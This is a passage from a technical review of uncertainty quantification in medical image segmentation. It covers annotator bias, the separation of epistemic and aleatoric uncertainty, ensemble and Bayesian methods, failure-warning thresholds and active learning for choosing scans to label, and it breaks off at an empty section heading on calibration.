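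However, the three biases in the table add up to only −0.005 because the loss penalizes the square of their sum. If all three researchers drew wider outlines than the clinician, this penalty would keep the biases from showing it. The clinician also started from the researchers' majority vote, so a bias they shared could easily have remained in the reference.

The variances are harder to interpret. The paper attributes them to inconsistency within each researcher's work, because separate U-Nets trained on each researcher's segmentations performed worst for the researcher with the largest variance. With three researchers, the rankings by variance and by U-Net performance would match by chance one time in six. No one segmented the same image twice, so the inconsistency wasn't measured directly. The variance also includes any consistent habit that a single bias can't describe, such as drawing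 the boundary too tightly on one side of the prostate.

The paper tests biases from −3 to 3 and variances from 0.1 to 3, and concludes that bias harms calibration more than variability does. Over these ranges, the formula makes that result likely whatever the data. For a pixel with m = 3 and v = 0, a bias of −3 lowers the probability from 99.9% to 50%, but a variance of 3 lowers it only to 93%.

It also treats the Gaussian process's own variance, v, as ambiguity in the image. This variance normally shrinks as similar training examples are added, as epistemic uncertainty does, so some of the predicted ambiguity may instead reflect a lack of data.

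### Telling skill from style

Suppose three annotators outline a nodule as six pixels across, and a fourth consistently draws the edge one pixel further in. The fourth annotator's mask covers about 44% of the area of the others'. STAPLE would estimate that the larger outline is correct and give the fourth annotator a sensitivity of 0.44. But if a surgeon removed the nodule and a pathologist measured it at four pixels across, the fourth annotator would be the most accurate. The masks would be the same whichever size was correct, so no calculation on them could reveal this.

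The methods therefore depend on what they accept as correct:

| Method | What it can reproduce | What it accepts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| STAPLE | One mask, and two error rates per annotator | The annotators' combined opinion on that scan |
| Zhang and colleagues | One mask, and each annotator's chance of marking each pixel | A single truth that leaves the annotators as unreliable as possible |
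| Pionono | Coherent masks in each annotator's manner | Consensus masks, if the dataset has them |
| ProSona | Coherent masks from tight to generous | No annotator in particular |
| Gaussian process | Each annotator's chance of marking each pixel | The clinician's masks |

The first two methods estimate skill, but a good annotator among colleagues who share a bias will get a low score. Pionono can show that the second pathologist differs from the rest, but the distance between two Gaussians doesn't show who is right. ProSona has no real annotators to judge. The Gaussian-process model comes closest to measuring skill, because it compares people with a named reference. But it would need a reference that didn't start from their own masks and a loss that didn't balance their biases. He also tested a network that learns a reliability weight for each annotator, and it correctly gave the lowest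 weight to a simulated outlier. But its loss needs the true mask, which is rarely available outside a simulation.

A developer who wants to rate or retrain annotators therefore needs some cases with an independent reference. Repeat segmentations are enough to check whether a model has captured an annotator's style, because the developer can test whether the model's imitation of that annotator matches their second attempt better than it matches a colleague's mask.

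Knowing who drew each mask is also useful without any judgement about skill. To represent a panel, a program can pick an annotator at random for each sample and draw a mask in that person's style. A hospital could change how often each annotator is picked when its staff change, or leave out an annotator whose instructions turned out to be different, without retraining the network. A standard Probabilistic U-Net can't do this because it blends everyone's masks into one distribution. But a model that uses annotators' identities can only imitate people whose masks it has learned from, so a new radiologist would have to segment some scans first.

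## Adding model uncertainty and testing whether the two kinds separate

A new scanner can cause worse errors than a new radiologist, because nothing in a Probabilistic U-Net's output shows that the scans have changed. Its prior network computes a mean and standard deviation for the latent variables from any image, even a photograph of a street, and the model then samples masks as usual. The amount of variation among these masks does not show whether the training data included similar scans.

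The trained network has one fixed set of weights, so it gives exactly one distribution of masks for each scan. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) says that a model that gives a single predictive distribution "pretends to have precise knowledge" of it. The network's epistemic uncertainty is therefore 0 by construction.

The Bayesian remedy is to treat the weights as uncertain too:

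p(Y | X, D) = ∫ p(Y | X, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Here D is the training data, θ is the network's weights, and p(θ | D) describes how plausible each setting of the weights is after training. This distribution is separate from the posterior network, which predicts latent numbers. Many settings fit the training scans about equally well. If they give different predictions for a new scan, the training data do not determine the answer. Nobody can compute this integral for a network with millions of weights, so developers approximate it using a few settings of the weights.

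### Ways to obtain several sets of weights

An ensemble is the most direct approach, but it multiplies the training cost by the number of members.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one training run, because each random set of switched-off activations acts as a different set of weights. Kohl and colleagues used it as a baseline. Valiuddin and colleagues note that the spread of the outputs depends more on the size of the weights than on the dropout rate, which the developer chooses.

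SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) also needs one training run. It saves the weights repeatedly towards the end of training, fits a Gaussian to the saved copies and draws new weights from it. SWAG-D, a version that needs less computation, leaves out the correlations between weights.

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that has already finished training. It places a Gaussian around the trained weights θ*:

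θ ~ N(θ*, H⁻¹)

The Hessian H describes how sharply the training loss curves around θ*. If the loss rises steeply when a weight changes, the data determine that weight precisely, so its Gaussian is narrow. For a single weight, a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and a curvature of 4 gives 0.5.

The full Hessian is far too large for a segmentation network. *Laplacian Segmentation Networks Improve Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zepf, Wanna and colleagues, 2023) approximates its diagonal, so the computation grows linearly with the number of pixels instead of quadratically. The paper combines this with a Stochastic Segmentation Network (SSN), so that the Gaussian over activations represents the annotators' disagreement and the Gaussian over weights represents model uncertainty.

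### Sampling masks within each set of weights

Any of these methods can be added to a Probabilistic U-Net. The program then has two sources of randomness and has to keep them apart:

1. For one set of weights, it draws several latent vectors and produces a lesion probability at every pixel for each draw.
2. It averages these probabilities, which gives one map for that set of weights.
3. It repeats both steps for every other set of weights.
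4. It applies the entropy split to the averaged maps.

Suppose that five Probabilistic U-Nets segment a nodule from a familiar scanner and include it in 73%, 74%, 75%, 76% and 77% of their samples. For a nodule from a new scanner, they do so in 20%, 70%, 90%, 97% and 98%. The average is 75% for both nodules, so the total uncertainty is 0.81 bits for both. Nearly all of the first nodule's uncertainty is aleatoric, while the second's is 0.48 bits aleatoric and 0.33 bits epistemic. Someone who pooled the samples without recording which network drew them would see no difference between the two scans.

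Valiuddin and colleagues say that researchers who add dropout to model epistemic uncertainty often make a related mistake: they report the total spread of the outputs as if it were all epistemic. Varying the weights lets researchers measure epistemic uncertainty, but they still have to separate it from aleatoric uncertainty.

Too few latent draws can also make epistemic uncertainty appear where there is none. If five identical networks each draw only ten masks of the familiar nodule, their averages will differ by chance, and the formula will give about 0.07 bits of epistemic uncertainty, or 9% of the aleatoric value. Doubling the number of draws roughly halves this error. Averaging the probabilities instead of the finished masks may also help. Christensen and colleagues found in early experiments that converting probabilities to finished masks either made the uncertainty measures worse or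 made no difference.

### The first systematic test

Kahl and colleagues built their ValUES framework to test whether the two kinds of uncertainty separate in practice. They asked four questions:

- Do aleatoric measures capture aleatoric uncertainty?
- Do epistemic measures capture aleatoric uncertainty?
- Do epistemic measures capture epistemic uncertainty?
- Do aleatoric measures capture epistemic uncertainty?

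If the two kinds of uncertainty separated cleanly, the answers to the four questions would be yes, no, yes and no, in that order. To answer the first two, Kahl and colleagues correlated each uncertainty map with the annotators' disagreement (NCC). To answer the other two, they tested how well each measure distinguished unfamiliar images from familiar ones (AUROC).

The toy data were blurred 3D spheres, which three simulated annotators outlined at different sizes. The unfamiliar toy images contained objects with other shapes, positions or brightness. The lung data came from 901 LIDC-IDRI nodules that all four radiologists had outlined. In one lung experiment, the researchers trained on solid nodules and tested on non-solid ones. In another, they trained on benign nodules and tested on malignant ones. For the street data, they trained on scenes from a computer game and tested on real photographs.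 They had randomly relabelled five classes in the game scenes a third of the time.

The table shows the results for an ensemble of five ordinary networks. For the AUROC columns, each image's score is the uncertainty of its most uncertain patch.

| Data | NCC, aleatoric measure | NCC, epistemic measure | AUROC, aleatoric measure | AUROC, epistemic measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
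| Lung, texture shift | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Lung, malignancy shift | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Street | 0.27 | −0.23 | 0.29 | 0.91 |

On the toy data, each measure clearly does better at its own task. But the AUROC values come from a test where the familiar images were blurred and the unfamiliar ones were sharp, which is the easiest case for separation. When no training or test images were ambiguous, the aleatoric measure detected unfamiliar objects almost as well as the epistemic one (0.94 versus 0.95).

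On the lung nodules, the epistemic map matched the radiologists' disagreement nearly as well as the aleatoric map did. These nodules had no blank masks, so the disagreement was mostly at the edges, where separately trained networks also tend to differ. The two measures were equally good at detecting malignant nodules.

The two measures separated well on the street data, but the ensemble's aleatoric map still matched the planted ambiguity poorly. It emphasised object borders, while the ambiguity covered whole objects. An SSN reached 0.70. Christensen and colleagues object that random relabelling simulates real ambiguity poorly, because a simple hand-written output layer could reproduce the relabelling perfectly.

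Kahl and colleagues conclude that researchers should show that separation works and is useful, rather than assume either. In their results, epistemic measures contained information about unfamiliar images on every dataset, but a high value on a lung scan could also mean that the nodule had a fuzzy edge.

### What test-time augmentation measures

Test-time augmentation keeps the model's weights fixed and varies the scan. The program flips the image or adds noise, segments each version, and reverses the flips so the masks line up. Ayhan and Berens (2018) and Wang and colleagues (2019) presented the variation among these masks as aleatoric, while Hu and colleagues (2019) presented it as epistemic. None of the three papers tested its claim directly.

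Kahl and colleagues argue for the epistemic interpretation. During training, the network learns to make the same prediction for a scan and its flipped copy. If its predictions for a new scan and the flipped copy differ, the scan must be unlike the training data in some way. Adding the scan to the training set would make the predictions agree, so the uncertainty is reducible.

Their results are consistent with this argument. On the street data, disagreement between the augmented versions detected real photographs with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.91 for the ensemble's epistemic measure. On the texture shift, it reached 0.59, compared with 0.52 for dropout and 0.65 for the ensemble. On the toy data, the NCC between this measure and the annotators' disagreement was 0.54, close to that of the ensemble's epistemic measure (0.51) and far below that of its aleatoric measure (0.84).

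The argument applies only to changes that were used in training and that leave the correct mask unchanged. A network trained without flipped scans may produce inconsistent masks even for patients like those in its training data, and strong noise can hide an edge and create real ambiguity. Within those limits, the method is an alternative to an ensemble that requires no additional training, though it needed 16 runs per lung nodule.

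### Nineteen combinations

Kahl and colleagues tested models of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. Zepf, Wanna and colleagues had already combined them in nine ways, pairing a U-Net or one of two SSNs with an ensemble, dropout or a Laplace approximation. The Laplace combinations detected unfamiliar images best on skin photographs and prostate scans, while dropout did better on brain scans. But aleatoric measures detected unfamiliar images about as well as epistemic ones, which Zepf and colleagues interpret as a sign that the two kinds of uncertainty were only weakly separated.

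In March 2026, Christensen and colleagues published a much larger comparison. They used four models of ambiguity: an ordinary softmax U-Net, an SSN, a Probabilistic U-Net and a diffusion model. They combined each with an ensemble of five networks, dropout, SWAG, SWAG-D or no model uncertainty. This gives 19 combinations rather than 20, because a softmax U-Net without model uncertainty has no variation to split. They repeated every experiment with five random seeds on LIDC-IDRI, NPC-170 and Chákṣu.

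Each combination had three tasks, and theory predicts which measure should suit each one:

- **Detecting unfamiliar images:** the epistemic measure, scored by AUROC. For Chákṣu, the unfamiliar photographs came from two other makes of camera. For the other datasets, the researchers altered the test scans, for example by adding noise.
- **Locating disagreement:** the aleatoric measure, scored by NCC with the annotators' variance.
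- **Calibration:** total uncertainty, scored by expected calibration error after a fitted rescaling.

To summarise how well the two kinds separate, they defined an entanglement proxy:

Δ = s (arctan(U_c / U_i) − π/4) / (π/4)

U_c is the score of the theoretically recommended measure for the task, and U_i is the score of a measure that is not recommended. The sign s is 1 when higher scores are better and −1 when lower scores are better. Δ is 0 if the two measures do equally well and positive if the recommended one does better. For the lung texture data in the table above, the ensemble's NCC scores of 0.49 and 0.39 would give a Δ of 0.14.

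Christensen and colleagues warn that Δ does not measure statistical dependence between the two kinds of uncertainty and that its absolute values should be interpreted cautiously. Δ can be close to 0 because both measures do well on an easy task. The formula also assumes that both scores are positive. The street data's scores of 0.27 and −0.23 would give a Δ of −2.1, which would suggest very poor separation even though the epistemic map contained no trace of the planted ambiguity.

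### The rankings

The researchers ranked the 19 combinations on each task and averaged the ranks. The table below shows their performance ranks averaged again over the three datasets, where 1 is the best possible value and 19 the worst.

| | None | Dropout | SWAG-D | SWAG | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax U-Net | – | 6.7 | 8.6 | 7.7 | 3.0 |
| SSN | 13.8 | 8.6 | 10.9 | 9.7 | 5.4 |
| Probabilistic U-Net | 16.4 | 12.8 | 15.0 | 13.4 | 9.3 |
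| Diffusion | 15.1 | 9.0 | 9.8 | 7.7 | 7.1 |

An ensemble was the best addition to every model of ambiguity, and an ensemble of ordinary softmax U-Nets ranked first overall. Among the methods that need less compute, dropout did slightly better on the whole. The Probabilistic U-Net ranked last in every column.

The order varied between datasets. The next table shows the ensembles' ranks for performance, followed by their ranks for the entanglement proxy.

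| Ensemble of | LIDC-IDRI | NPC-170 | Chákṣu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax U-Nets | 4.8 / 6.4 | 1.6 / 4.8 | 2.5 / 5.0 |
| SSNs | 7.9 / 10.3 | 2.8 / 5.1 | 5.5 / 5.6 |
| Probabilistic U-Nets | 8.4 / 9.1 | 12.6 / 6.7 | 6.9 / 6.2 |
| Diffusion models | 3.7 / 6.5 | 7.8 / 7.7 | 9.8 / 7.5 |

On LIDC-IDRI, the diffusion ensemble had the best performance rank, although its lead over the softmax ensemble was within the margin of error. The Probabilistic U-Net did worst on NPC-170, where Liu and colleagues had found its samples practically identical. The same failure may have occurred here.

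Ensembles also had the best proxy values. Christensen and colleagues suggest that members with different random starts learn distinct solutions. Dropout and SWAG take all their weights from a single training run, so they may miss some of the epistemic variation, which would then be counted as aleatoric.

However, the comparison is biased against the Probabilistic U-Net. None of the three tasks scores a whole mask. A softmax U-Net outputs the share of annotators who would mark each pixel, while a Probabilistic U-Net has to estimate that share from ten draws, which adds noise. The researchers also gave each of the Probabilistic U-Net's three networks fewer feature maps to keep the models about the same size. The results therefore show that it is a poor choice for making uncertainty maps, but they are weak evidence about the quality of its masks.

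Christensen and colleagues list several other limits. The datasets are small. They cut 3D scans into 2D slices and cropped the images around the structure of interest, which makes segmentation unnaturally easy. They left out test-time augmentation and methods that detect unfamiliar scans from a network's internal features. They did not vary the size of the networks, track entanglement during training, or carry out large-scale clinical validation.

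### Why the epistemic values are so small

In every combination that varied the weights, the average epistemic uncertainty was less than a fifth of the aleatoric uncertainty, even on unfamiliar images. Total uncertainty was therefore almost the same as aleatoric uncertainty and was little more useful than it for the calibration task. Multiplying the epistemic values by a constant before adding them did not help.

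Christensen and colleagues call this *epistemic collapse*. It differs from posterior collapse, where a model ignores its latent variable. Epistemic collapse was worst for dropout and SWAG-D, and worse for softmax models than for generative ones. Part of the gap between softmax and generative models may be an artefact, because with ten latent draws per set of weights, chance alone can give a generative model an epistemic value nearly a tenth of its aleatoric one. Softmax models don't have this noise.

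Epistemic values can still be higher for unfamiliar scans than for familiar ones even when they are tiny, so the measure remains useful for detecting unfamiliar scans. But it is misleading to read the numbers as amounts, for example by concluding that 90% of the uncertainty about a scan is due to ambiguity.

### A dispute over models with one set of weights

Kahl and colleagues also proposed a way to split the uncertainty of an SSN or a Probabilistic U-Net with fixed weights. They treat each latent draw as a separate network but swap the usual labels. Disagreement between draws counts as aleatoric, because the latent variable z is meant to represent disagreement between annotators. The entropy that remains once z is known counts as epistemic. They reason that on a familiar scan, a well-trained model's prediction should have no uncertainty left once z is fixed.

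Swapping the labels works for the nodule with three outlines and one blank mask if z fully determines whether the nodule appears. Variation between draws of z then accounts for all 0.81 bits, leaving none to be labeled epistemic. The swap fails wherever the latent variable cannot represent the disagreement. At an edge pixel that half the annotators mark, a model with coarse latent variables may output 0.5 for every z. Under the swapped labels, this would count as 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty, although more training scans would not reduce it.

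The SSN in the ValUES study had this problem on the lung texture data. The epistemic measure matched the radiologists' disagreement slightly better than the swapped aleatoric measure did, with an NCC of 0.64 versus 0.59. Kahl and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty at the borders that the SSN's random variable had not captured. On the street data, the measures behaved as intended, with an NCC of 0.70 for the aleatoric measure and only 0.05 for the epistemic one.

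Christensen and colleagues argue against splitting the uncertainty of such models. They know of no formal theory that supports the split, and their own models without varied weights showed no meaningful pattern with either set of labels. Their objection seems right in principle. The entropy that remains after fixing z is not epistemic just because it is called that. It may rise on unusual scans and could still be a useful warning signal, but a developer would have to test that.

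### What could cause the entanglement

One possible cause is the entropy formula. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) identify incoherences in both of its terms and question whether total uncertainty should be a sum of two parts at all.

The formula can mix the two kinds of uncertainty because the same disagreement between networks gives a lower epistemic uncertainty at pixels that are already ambiguous. If two networks give probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, their epistemic uncertainty is 0.03 bits. If they give 0.8 and 1, it is 0.11 bits, almost four times as much for the same difference of 0.2.

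If an ensemble has learned nothing about a pixel, so that its members' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula gives 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and only 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. Ignorance raises both terms, but it raises the aleatoric one more, which may help explain why aleatoric measures often detect unfamiliar scans. The ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty is only 0.39 even in this case, so the ratio of one fifth is not as low as it seems.

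One alternative to mutual information is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between pairs of networks, which has no upper limit and so rises sharply when networks confidently contradict each other. In experiments by Zepf, Wanna and colleagues, this measure and the variance of the networks' average predictions both detected unfamiliar images better than mutual information did.

Training is another possible cause. Bengs and colleagues proved in 2022 that minimising a loss does not reward faithful estimates of epistemic uncertainty. The cross-entropy loss compares a predicted probability with a label, and the label contains no information about how certain the network should be of its predicted 0.75. Training pushes every member of an ensemble towards that value, so their disagreement is whatever training did not remove.

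Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, makes this precise for models that fit their training data exactly. The variance between members of an ensemble at a new point x is

α² ‖P_N x‖²

where α is the scale of the random starting weights and P_N x is the part of x that lies in directions the training data do not cover. Doubling α quadruples the disagreement, although neither the data nor the patient has changed. The size of the number is therefore partly a result of how the developer set up the training. But the second factor does grow as x moves away from the training data, which fits the finding that ensembles are good at ranking scans by unfamiliarity.

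The third explanation is the size of modern networks. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, measures the disagreement between the average predictions of several ensembles. As each ensemble gains members, these averages converge on the same prediction, so the disagreement falls to zero. Kirsch confirmed this with 24 image classifiers. Combining them into larger sub-ensembles made the epistemic uncertainty on unfamiliar photographs collapse, and the photographs gradually became harder to identify as unfamiliar.

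Kirsch suggests that a wide network may behave like an ensemble, because its layers average over many units. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, epistemic uncertainty shrank as the networks became wider, while accuracy stayed the same. Detection of unfamiliar images still improved slightly, so the smaller values did not make the ranking worse. Kirsch also recovered some of the lost uncertainty by splitting a trained network into different sub-models.

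Christensen and colleagues consider this a promising remedy, but nobody has shown that width causes the small values in their segmentation networks. All their models had between 15.8 and 16.9 million parameters, so the comparison could not reveal an effect of size.

### Criticism of the distinction, and its defence

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the trouble lies in the concepts, because researchers use two words for too many quantities, including noise in the data, a model's errors, and the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited training. The entropy terms only estimate how much uncertainty more data would leave or remove, and the estimates can be highly inaccurate. In the example of complete ignorance, the formula predicts that 0.72 bits would remain, but more data might show that every annotator marks the pixel, which would leave none.

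The proposed alternative defines uncertainty as the loss someone should expect after making the best available choice in a particular decision. If a clinic needs to estimate a lesion's area with a small squared error, the right measure is the variance of the area. For a region of 100 pixels that is equally likely to be all lesion or all healthy, the best guess is 50 pixels and the expected squared error is 2,500, which a map of per-pixel entropy would not provide.

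Young criticises the claim that epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data would remove. Suppose that a bright rim around a nodule appears only on scanner B, and that it is either lesion or artefact, depending on a setting that nobody recorded. All the training scans come from scanner A. Someone who knew the setting would have no uncertainty, so the standard measure counts the full one bit of uncertainty as epistemic. Yet a million more scans from scanner A would not reduce it, while one labelled scan from scanner B would remove it.

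Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere would reduce. Young concedes that defining epistemic uncertainty by more *suitable* data avoids the contradiction. But a common test of epistemic measures, which Kendall and Gal also used, is whether they fall as the training set grows. Even a perfect measure of uncertainty about scanner B would not fall.

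Experiments on ordinary image classification raise further doubts about whether the two kinds of uncertainty separate. *Position* (2026) cites results from Mucsányi et al., Schweighofer et al., and Kotelevskii et al. in which aleatoric measures detected unfamiliar images better than epistemic ones.

The distinction still has defenders. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, link the importance of the distinction to the use of machine learning where safety matters. *JUCAL* (2026) explains it using a hypothetical person who knows exactly how often each label occurs for a given input. This person's remaining uncertainty about the next label is aleatoric, and the gap between a model's knowledge and this person's is epistemic.

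The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty moves if the model receives other inputs, such as a second scan. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same point with a coin toss, which is random to most people but partly predictable to someone who knows the coin's exact physical state. The distinction is clear only within a chosen model of the problem, which is a good reason to state the inputs and the labelling process but not to abandon the distinction.

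Kirsch also defends mutual information as a measure because it estimates how much new data would reduce the uncertainty, as long as training updates the model in an approximately Bayesian way. Young's results suggest that ensembles may not meet this condition.

The strongest argument for separating the two kinds of uncertainty is practical. In their 2024 paper, Zepf and colleagues propose that a system should first use epistemic uncertainty to check whether a scan is familiar, and only then use its model of annotator disagreement. An unfamiliar scan needs a person to take over, while an ambiguous one needs a second opinion. A developer can use this design even if the entropy formula doesn't measure either quantity exactly, as long as each score has passed a test on the task it is used for.

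### When a generative model is still needed

Christensen and colleagues conclude that an ensemble of softmax U-Nets is enough unless a generative model is required. A generative model is needed to produce whole alternative masks, or quantities computed from them such as the spread of a tumour's volume, because separate pixel probabilities provide neither. Zepf and colleagues likewise advise against deterministic models when annotators' masks fall into distinct groups.

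A developer who needs both masks and a warning about unfamiliar scans has two reasonable options. The first is to train a single generative model for the masks and a separate softmax ensemble for the warning. This separates the two tasks, but the warning is based on which scans are unfamiliar to the ensemble, and the generative model may fail on different ones. The second is to train an ensemble of generative models. SSNs are the best candidates because their ensemble had the second-best average rank and each member can generate coherent masks with little computation. A diffusion ensemble did better on lung nodules but needed much more computation per mask.

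With an ensemble of generative models, the program should record which network produced each mask. Pooling the masks does little harm on a familiar scan, because the networks mostly produce each kind of mask in similar proportions. On an unfamiliar scan, the pooled masks will also vary because the networks have learned different things, and a doctor could mistake this added variation for disagreement among radiologists.

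## Turning uncertainty into warnings and requests for new labels

A clinic that segments hundreds of scans a day needs software that flags the few whose masks are probably wrong, because doctors can't study an uncertainty map for every scan. Developers also want to use uncertainty to choose which scans to annotate next. Anyone who acts on predictions with a probability of 0.9 needs about nine in ten of them to be correct.

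### Uncertain pixels and wrong pixels

In 2021, Czolbe and colleagues tested whether uncertain pixels are the ones a network misclassifies. They trained a plain U-Net, an ensemble, a dropout network and a Probabilistic U-Net on lung nodules and on photographs of skin lesions, and measured total uncertainty at each pixel. With every model, misclassified pixels tended to be more uncertain than correct ones. On the lung images, the median uncertainty was below 0.1 bits where all four annotators agreed and above 0.7 bits where they disagreed. Three-to-one and two-to-two splits gave similar values, as expected from their entropies of 0.81 and 1 bit.

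The plain U-Net did about as well as the more elaborate models, which makes sense because the test evaluates each pixel separately.

The warning has two weaknesses. On the lung images, every model was also very uncertain about lesion pixels that it had labelled correctly, so a doctor who checked all the uncertain pixels would find many that needed no correction. In one skin photograph, the network drew a wrong outline with hardly any uncertainty. A warning threshold low enough to catch such a mask would flag nearly everything else too.

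### From a map to one score per scan

A clinic sends whole scans for review, so the software has to reduce each scan's uncertainty map to one number. Czolbe and colleagues summed the entropy of all the pixels, which tends to give higher scores to scans with large lesions.

Two scans are each cropped to 128 by 128 pixels. The first crop shows a nodule 60 pixels across that is certainly there, with 0.5 bits of uncertainty at each of the roughly 188 pixels in its one-pixel-wide rim. The second shows a possible nodule six pixels across, and the network gives each of its 28 pixels a lesion probability of 0.6, or 0.97 bits of uncertainty. The second scan needs a doctor's review much more than the first.

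| Way of computing the score | Large, clear nodule | Small, doubtful nodule |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over all pixels | 94 | 27 |
| Average over all pixels | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| Average over the predicted lesion | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Highest sum in any 10-by-10 patch | about 7 | 27 |
| Average of pixels above 0.3 bits | 0.5 | 0.97 |

The sum and the overall average rank the scans in the wrong order. The other three scores rank them correctly, but each has its own faults. If the network gave the small nodule a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.6, its uncertainty would be the same, but the predicted mask would be blank, so the average over the predicted lesion would be undefined. The average above a threshold can fall when uncertainty rises. For example, two pixels at 0.8 and 0.25 bits give a score of 0.8 because only the first is above the threshold. If both rise by 0.1, the second passes the threshold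 too, and the score drops to 0.63.

In *Better than Average*, Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues (2026) compared these and other scores on ten combinations of familiar and unfamiliar images, from lung scans to drone photographs of crops. In six of the ten, the overall average, the usual default, detected unfamiliar images about as well as guessing. It did very well when the familiar nodules were benign and the unfamiliar ones malignant, but malignant nodules are larger, so a score that mostly measures size would also do well there.

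To test how well each score identified bad masks, they discarded the most uncertain images first and measured the overlap error of those that remained. The best score averaged the uncertainty of the N most uncertain pixels, where N was the number of pixels in the predicted foreground. Averaging over the whole image performed worst. No score was best everywhere, so they also combined several by fitting a probability distribution to the scores of familiar images and flagging images whose combination of scores was improbable. This method was among the best on both tasks, but it needs a large, representative set of familiar images and did poorly on tissue slides from an unfamiliar medical centre.

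*U-SEG* (2026), another broad comparison, somewhat favours image-level scores overall, which suggests that the choice depends on the images. Kahl and colleagues recommend trying several scores, which takes little extra computation because they can all be computed from the same saved maps.

Another option is to train a second network to estimate the quality of the first network's masks. In *Leveraging Uncertainty Estimates for Predicting Segmentation Quality*, DeVries and Taylor (2018) gave the second network the image, the predicted mask and the uncertainty map, and trained it to predict the mask's IoU with the reference. They counted an IoU below 0.7 as a failure. On skin photographs, adding the uncertainty map raised the AUROC for detecting failures from 0.80 to 0.88. A map of plain softmax probabilities worked as well as one from dropout. However, the second network's training data must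 include bad masks, so if the first network does very well on its own training images, developers need separate images to obtain them.

### Setting the threshold for a warning

*Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) gives a procedure that other developers could copy. The researchers counted a mask of the hippocampus, a small structure in the brain, as failed if its Dice score was below 0.82 or its boundary error was above 2.5 mm. They computed uncertainty over the area covered by any predicted mask, plus a one-voxel margin. They used 30% of the cases to find the best uncertainty threshold and applied it unchanged to the other 70%.

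Their definition of "best" was the highest F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of failures flagged, FP the number of good masks flagged, and FN the number of failures missed. The formula weights false alarms and missed failures equally. Suppose 10 of 100 masks are failures. A threshold that flags 12 masks and catches 6 failures has an F1 of 0.55, while one that flags 30 masks and catches 9 failures has an F1 of 0.45. A clinic might well prefer the second, which misses one failure instead of four. It should decide how many extra reviews a caught failure is worth before choosing a threshold.

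*IMPACT-Seg* (2026) computes uncertainty inside each predicted organ or along its edge, so an organ that the network misses completely gets no uncertainty score. The paper leaves these cases out of its detection scores and reports them separately as undetectable failures. For lung nodules, a missed lesion may be the most serious error, so a developer needs an uncertainty score that also covers the area outside the predicted mask. Even that score will fail to flag the lesion if the network predicts healthy tissue there with low uncertainty.

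### Choosing which scans to label

Active learning uses uncertainty to save annotators' time. A network trained on a few labelled scans scores the unlabelled ones for uncertainty, annotators segment those with the highest scores, and the network trains again on the larger set.

Czolbe and colleagues started with 50 images and added 25 in each of ten rounds, choosing those with the highest summed entropy. On both datasets, every model they tried learned faster from randomly chosen images. On the lung data, the most uncertain images were often the ones the annotators disagreed on, so the added images often came with contradictory masks. More labels cannot remove aleatoric uncertainty, so a strategy based on total uncertainty will keep selecting ambiguous nodules.

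Kahl and colleagues reply that the summed score may have selected large objects. Czolbe and colleagues had noticed that the selected lung images contained unusually large lesions, which skewed the training set. The skin photographs support this explanation. Uncertainty-based selection did worse there too, and conflicting masks cannot have been the reason because each photograph has only one mask.

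Kahl and colleagues used patch and threshold scores on lung nodules and found that selecting images by epistemic uncertainty usually worked better than selecting them by total uncertainty, as theory predicts. But even with these better scores, the gains over random selection were marginal.

*nnActive* (Lüth, Traub and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test so far on 3D medical scans, with more than 7,500 training runs on four datasets of the heart, abdomen, kidneys and hippocampus. Annotators rarely need to segment an entire 3D scan, so each method selected small blocks. All five uncertainty-based methods beat purely random selection. But random blocks are mostly background, and an annotator looking for useful examples would not choose them that way. The researchers therefore added a second random strategy, which placed two thirds of the blocks on or at the edge of a randomly chosen structure.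 None of the uncertainty-based methods reliably beat it.

The results varied a great deal between datasets:

- On kidney tumours and the hippocampus, uncertainty helped. The networks trained on structure-centred random blocks produced many false kidneys and tumours because they had seen too little of the varied background.
- On abdominal scans with 15 organs, uncertainty-based selection lost. It kept choosing similar blocks, and the network sometimes failed completely on small organs such as the adrenal glands.
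- With few labels, the highest-scoring blocks were often near-duplicates. Adding random noise to the ranking made the selection more varied and more reliable.

Total uncertainty did best overall among the five methods, ahead of mutual information, the usual epistemic measure. This seems to contradict the argument about ambiguous nodules. Total uncertainty may have done well here because most structures in these scans have clearer borders than a faint nodule, so less of it came from disagreement that more labels can't resolve.

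Selecting blocks by total uncertainty also produced those with the most foreground, which take longest to annotate. A block of plain background has as many voxels as a block full of organ borders, but an annotator can finish the background block almost immediately. Active learning may therefore greatly reduce the number of blocks to annotate while saving little annotation time. Lüth and colleagues also found that selecting fewer blocks per round and training for longer both improved the results but required more computing.

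*Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (2026) tested a newer method, ClaSP PE, on the same benchmark. It had the most consistent lead over the random strategies and the older uncertainty-based ones. The result is encouraging, but it comes from the same four datasets on which the older methods' faults had been found, so tests on other organs would be more convincing. Developers can't easily compare strategies on their own data, because they would have to pay for several sets of labels, and the strategies are meant to reduce labeling.

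Random selection centred on the structures of interest is a sensible way to start a new project. Where annotators disagree, extra money may be better spent on more annotations of the same scans, which would at least show how much they disagree.

### Making probabilities match frequencies

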